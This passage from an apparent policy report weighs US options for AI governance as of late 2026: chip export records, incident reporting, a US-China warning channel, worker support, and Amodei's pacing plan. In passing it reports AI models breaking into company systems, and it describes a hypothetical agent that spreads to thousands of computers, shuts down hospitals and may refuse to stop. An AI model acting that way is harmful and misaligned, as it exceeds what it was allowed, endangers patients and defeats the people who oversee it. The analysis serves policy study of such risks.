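The customer records that BIS began to require in November 2026 could also help a safety regulator find frontier training abroad. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s (roughly 460 million TPP) running for 100 days at 40% of their peak performance. The licensing threshold for Chinese and other restricted customers is 12 million TPP, less than 3% of that total, so a Chinese company should appear in the records long before it could rent enough chips in one place for such a run. But the rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, so a safety regulator would need separate reports from them.

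Reports about chips could also help both to enforce export controls and to protect model weights. As introduced, the Chip Security Act would make exporters report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Tampering with servers can be a sign that someone is trying to steal model weights.

Incident reports are also necessary for the planned warning channel between the United States and China. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to make its own developers report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Triolo thinks an agent's unauthorised access to foreign websites is likely to trigger a warning. The American state laws wouldn't normally require developers to report such a break-in unless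 it caused deaths or enormous damage. The channel could therefore carry few reports until Congress or the states widen their definition of an incident.

Worker support needs different data. Anthropic proposes requiring AI developers and other firms to report how businesses use AI and how this affects their workforces. It also proposes a small government unit to track AI's spread by sector and warn when a response is needed. A token tax would provide some of this information, because developers would have to report how much AI use they sold.

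Sharing reports may lead developers to report less, for fear that an account of a safety problem will lead to an export ban. The fear is reasonable, since the order against Fable 5 followed a research report about a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting the penalties for problems that developers report promptly, while keeping full penalties for concealment.

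### Whether worker support reduces opposition to AI

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes hostility to data centres as largely an outlet for broader economic anxiety about AI. If so, support for displaced workers could reduce demand for local bans on data centres. But opponents mention the environment more often than distrust of AI, and unemployment benefits wouldn't address environmental complaints.

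Research on trade offers some support for a weaker version of the argument. The political scientist Yotam Margalit found in 2011 that job losses from foreign competition reduced the incumbent president's vote, but by less in places where the government had approved more of the affected workers for Trade Adjustment Assistance. His finding concerns anger at a politician, which is different from support for banning a technology. Nobody appears to have tested whether aid changes people's minds about data centres.

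Measures that deal with electricity bills and local disruption are more likely to help. Anthropic has pledged to cover electricity price increases caused by its data centres. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena in September that he planned a bill to give communities more power to negotiate with data-centre developers. Worker support is more relevant to proposals to stop employers from replacing staff, because people who fear losing their income have less reason to demand such limits if they can count on help.

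Failing to win public consent could undermine the other tools. If local bans on data centres forced developers to build abroad, more chips would leave the country, and BIS would have more sites to check.

### Chip controls and talks with China

China has less reason to cooperate on safety with a country that is trying to limit its computing power. In May 2026 Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, suggested that the US and Chinese governments discuss chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere for AI talks, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

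The export controls haven't stopped talks between the US and China. On 25 September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up the channel for incidents. The two official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and China calls it AI. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release.

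None of this limits what either country builds. Chris McGuire, who supports strong chip controls, told a panel quoted by VOA that the September results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve together, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. Amodei is more hopeful. He argues that widening the American lead over the next three to five years could make room to negotiate limits, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might later seek a shared speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

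A wider lead could instead make China unwilling to accept any limit that would keep it behind. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement on strategic nuclear weapons in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. This is only one precedent, but it shows that an agreement doesn't require one side to be clearly ahead.

Chip controls also make a broad agreement harder to verify. If Chinese developers used mainly Nvidia chips, the United States and China could agree to use built-in location checks and sales records. If the controls lead Chinese developers to use Huawei's chips, American inspectors would need China's help just to count the chips. An agreement to share warnings doesn't have this problem, so it is a more realistic first step.

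### Work abroad and the advantage of size

A developer cannot easily avoid a safety rule on sales by moving abroad, because it has to meet the rule to sell to American customers, wherever it trained the model. A waiting period for internal research is easier to evade, because a developer could continue the forbidden work at a foreign subsidiary, where American inspectors would need the host government's help. BIS could support the waiting period by refusing chips to data centres that hosted such work, but this would require new licence conditions for the many countries that can now buy chips freely.

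Waiting periods also favour large companies. A start-up that spends $1 billion a year and has no revenue would use up almost $250 million of its investors' money in 90 days, while an established developer could keep selling its current models. Chip licensing can have a similar effect, because a cloud company with one approval for many countries can build faster than a smaller rival that has to apply each time.

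In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to giving Amodei so much influence over the pace of AI when his company is winning the race. The objection applies to any leading company, since a common slowdown could protect its position. Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult and need government support. Antitrust law usually forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. A public agency should therefore set the length of any delay and publish its reasons. Exempting small companies, as Amodei proposes, would help most start-ups, but not one about to reach the frontier.

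### The packages on offer

Members of Congress and Amodei have proposed combinations of these tools. The table compares the main federal bills with Amodei's proposals from June, September and November 2026.

| | Main bills in Congress | Amodei, June | Amodei, September and November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Three bills attached to the NDAA | Tighter controls, coordinated with allies | Controls on chips and on remote access from China |
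| Safety | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act | Mandatory outside testing and a power to block releases | Also embedded evaluators and a power to block training or internal use |
| Workers | Separate bills on benefits, training and data | Wage insurance, training, tax credits for keeping staff, and long-term income support if needed | No new measures in the three steps or five principles |
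| Waiting period before using a new model for research | None | None | 60 to 90 days |
| China | A planned bill to allow joint safety research | A coalition of democracies | Narrow agreements first |

Each of the congressional bills can pass without the others. In September Representative Obernolte said that Congress could combine the pieces of his AI package into one bill for a vote in December, according to Saxena, but the FRONTIER Act was still under revision at the start of that month. If the chip bills pass alone, American developers may get a longer lead without any duty to use it for safety. Another draft, Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act of March 2026, instead combines audits for political bias with rules on children's online safety and on copying people's voices or likenesses, according to Mondaq.

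Amodei's pacing plan connects the parts more closely. Its three steps are outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with China while the chip controls remain. The evaluators would have desks, badges and laptops, much like internal risk staff, so they could check whether companies kept to the limits. The November essay adds five principles for legislation. Under these, a federal law would leave states free to set stricter rules, and companies that followed it could still be liable for harm caused by carelessness, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

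Amodei's plan has gaps. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi supports much of the plan but doubts that audits will be strict enough, because developers can game risk reports. He also says that evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised. Amodei would let regulators block models that pass capability thresholds without safeguards to match, but he doesn't say what the thresholds should be.

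Anthropic has voluntarily begun to follow parts of the plan. It has paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using newly trained ones in research on future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The remaining steps depend on governments that have shown little interest in slowing down. Trump rejected the September proposal and Beijing called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

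### If adoption is slow

The paper *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI's largest economic and social effects will take decades. It recommends that governments first reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. It argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would do more harm than good if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

In this case, governments should start by collecting better data on jobs and incidents, then repair unemployment insurance, which would be useful in any recession. Published safety plans and incident reports would be enough for most purposes, though models that showed unusually dangerous abilities would need short reviews. There would be little reason to delay research.

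Investment accounts for the public would have time to grow. At a 5% annual return, $1,000 becomes about $2,650 in 20 years but only about $1,100 in two. The case for blocking chip sales would weaken, because Huawei would have more time to replace Nvidia's chips. Controls on chipmaking machines would matter more, since they slow Huawei's suppliers.

### If job losses are rapid

Governments should first pay unemployment benefits through existing systems and extend them automatically as employment falls. They should then help people outside those systems. Anthropic proposes monthly payments for workers whose benefits have run out and for new jobseekers who have searched without success, including the graduate the insurer never hired. The payments would be higher for people who took jobs in fields with shortages, such as health care.

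Wage insurance and training should follow once it is clear which jobs are still available. Congress could borrow at first, then raise taxes on AI or capital as the gains appear. Anthropic would limit the pace of displacement only in a recession-level shock. It warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could make a permanent one worse by tying income more closely to having a job. If people stayed out of work for years, Anthropic would gradually replace benefits based on old salaries with a common minimum.

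Chip controls would do almost nothing for these workers. A waiting period for new models wouldn't help quickly either, because employers could keep replacing staff with the models already on sale.

### If there is a serious accident

Developers have already had several smaller accidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May 2026, but Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal.

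Suppose that an American developer's agents spread to thousands of computers and shut down hospitals in several countries. The most useful order would be:

1. The developer stops the model. If it refuses or can't, the government orders it to stop and has cloud companies cut off the computing power that the agents use. Customer records would help to find it.
2. The developer warns the victims and reports to the authorities within hours. The US government uses the new channel to tell China what happened, so that Beijing doesn't mistake the accident for an attack.
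3. Independent investigators look for the cause, and other developers check their own models for the same fault before releasing new ones.
4. If the fault is widespread, the government halts the relevant training until developers can show that they have fixed it.

As of early December 2026, the United States had no safety statute that clearly authorized the first order, so officials might again rely on a doubtful use of export law. Chip controls would become important at the fourth step, because a 90-day halt by every American developer could use up most of a four-month lead. The government would therefore have good reason to keep the controls in place and ask China to halt similar work. Hospital staff who lost pay during the shutdown could claim ordinary unemployment benefits without proving that AI was responsible.

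The first step would fail if the agents ran on open weights that people had already downloaded. Governments would then have to find and disconnect the affected computers and repair the software that the agents had exploited. If the model was Chinese, they would also need Beijing's help to learn how its developer had trained it.
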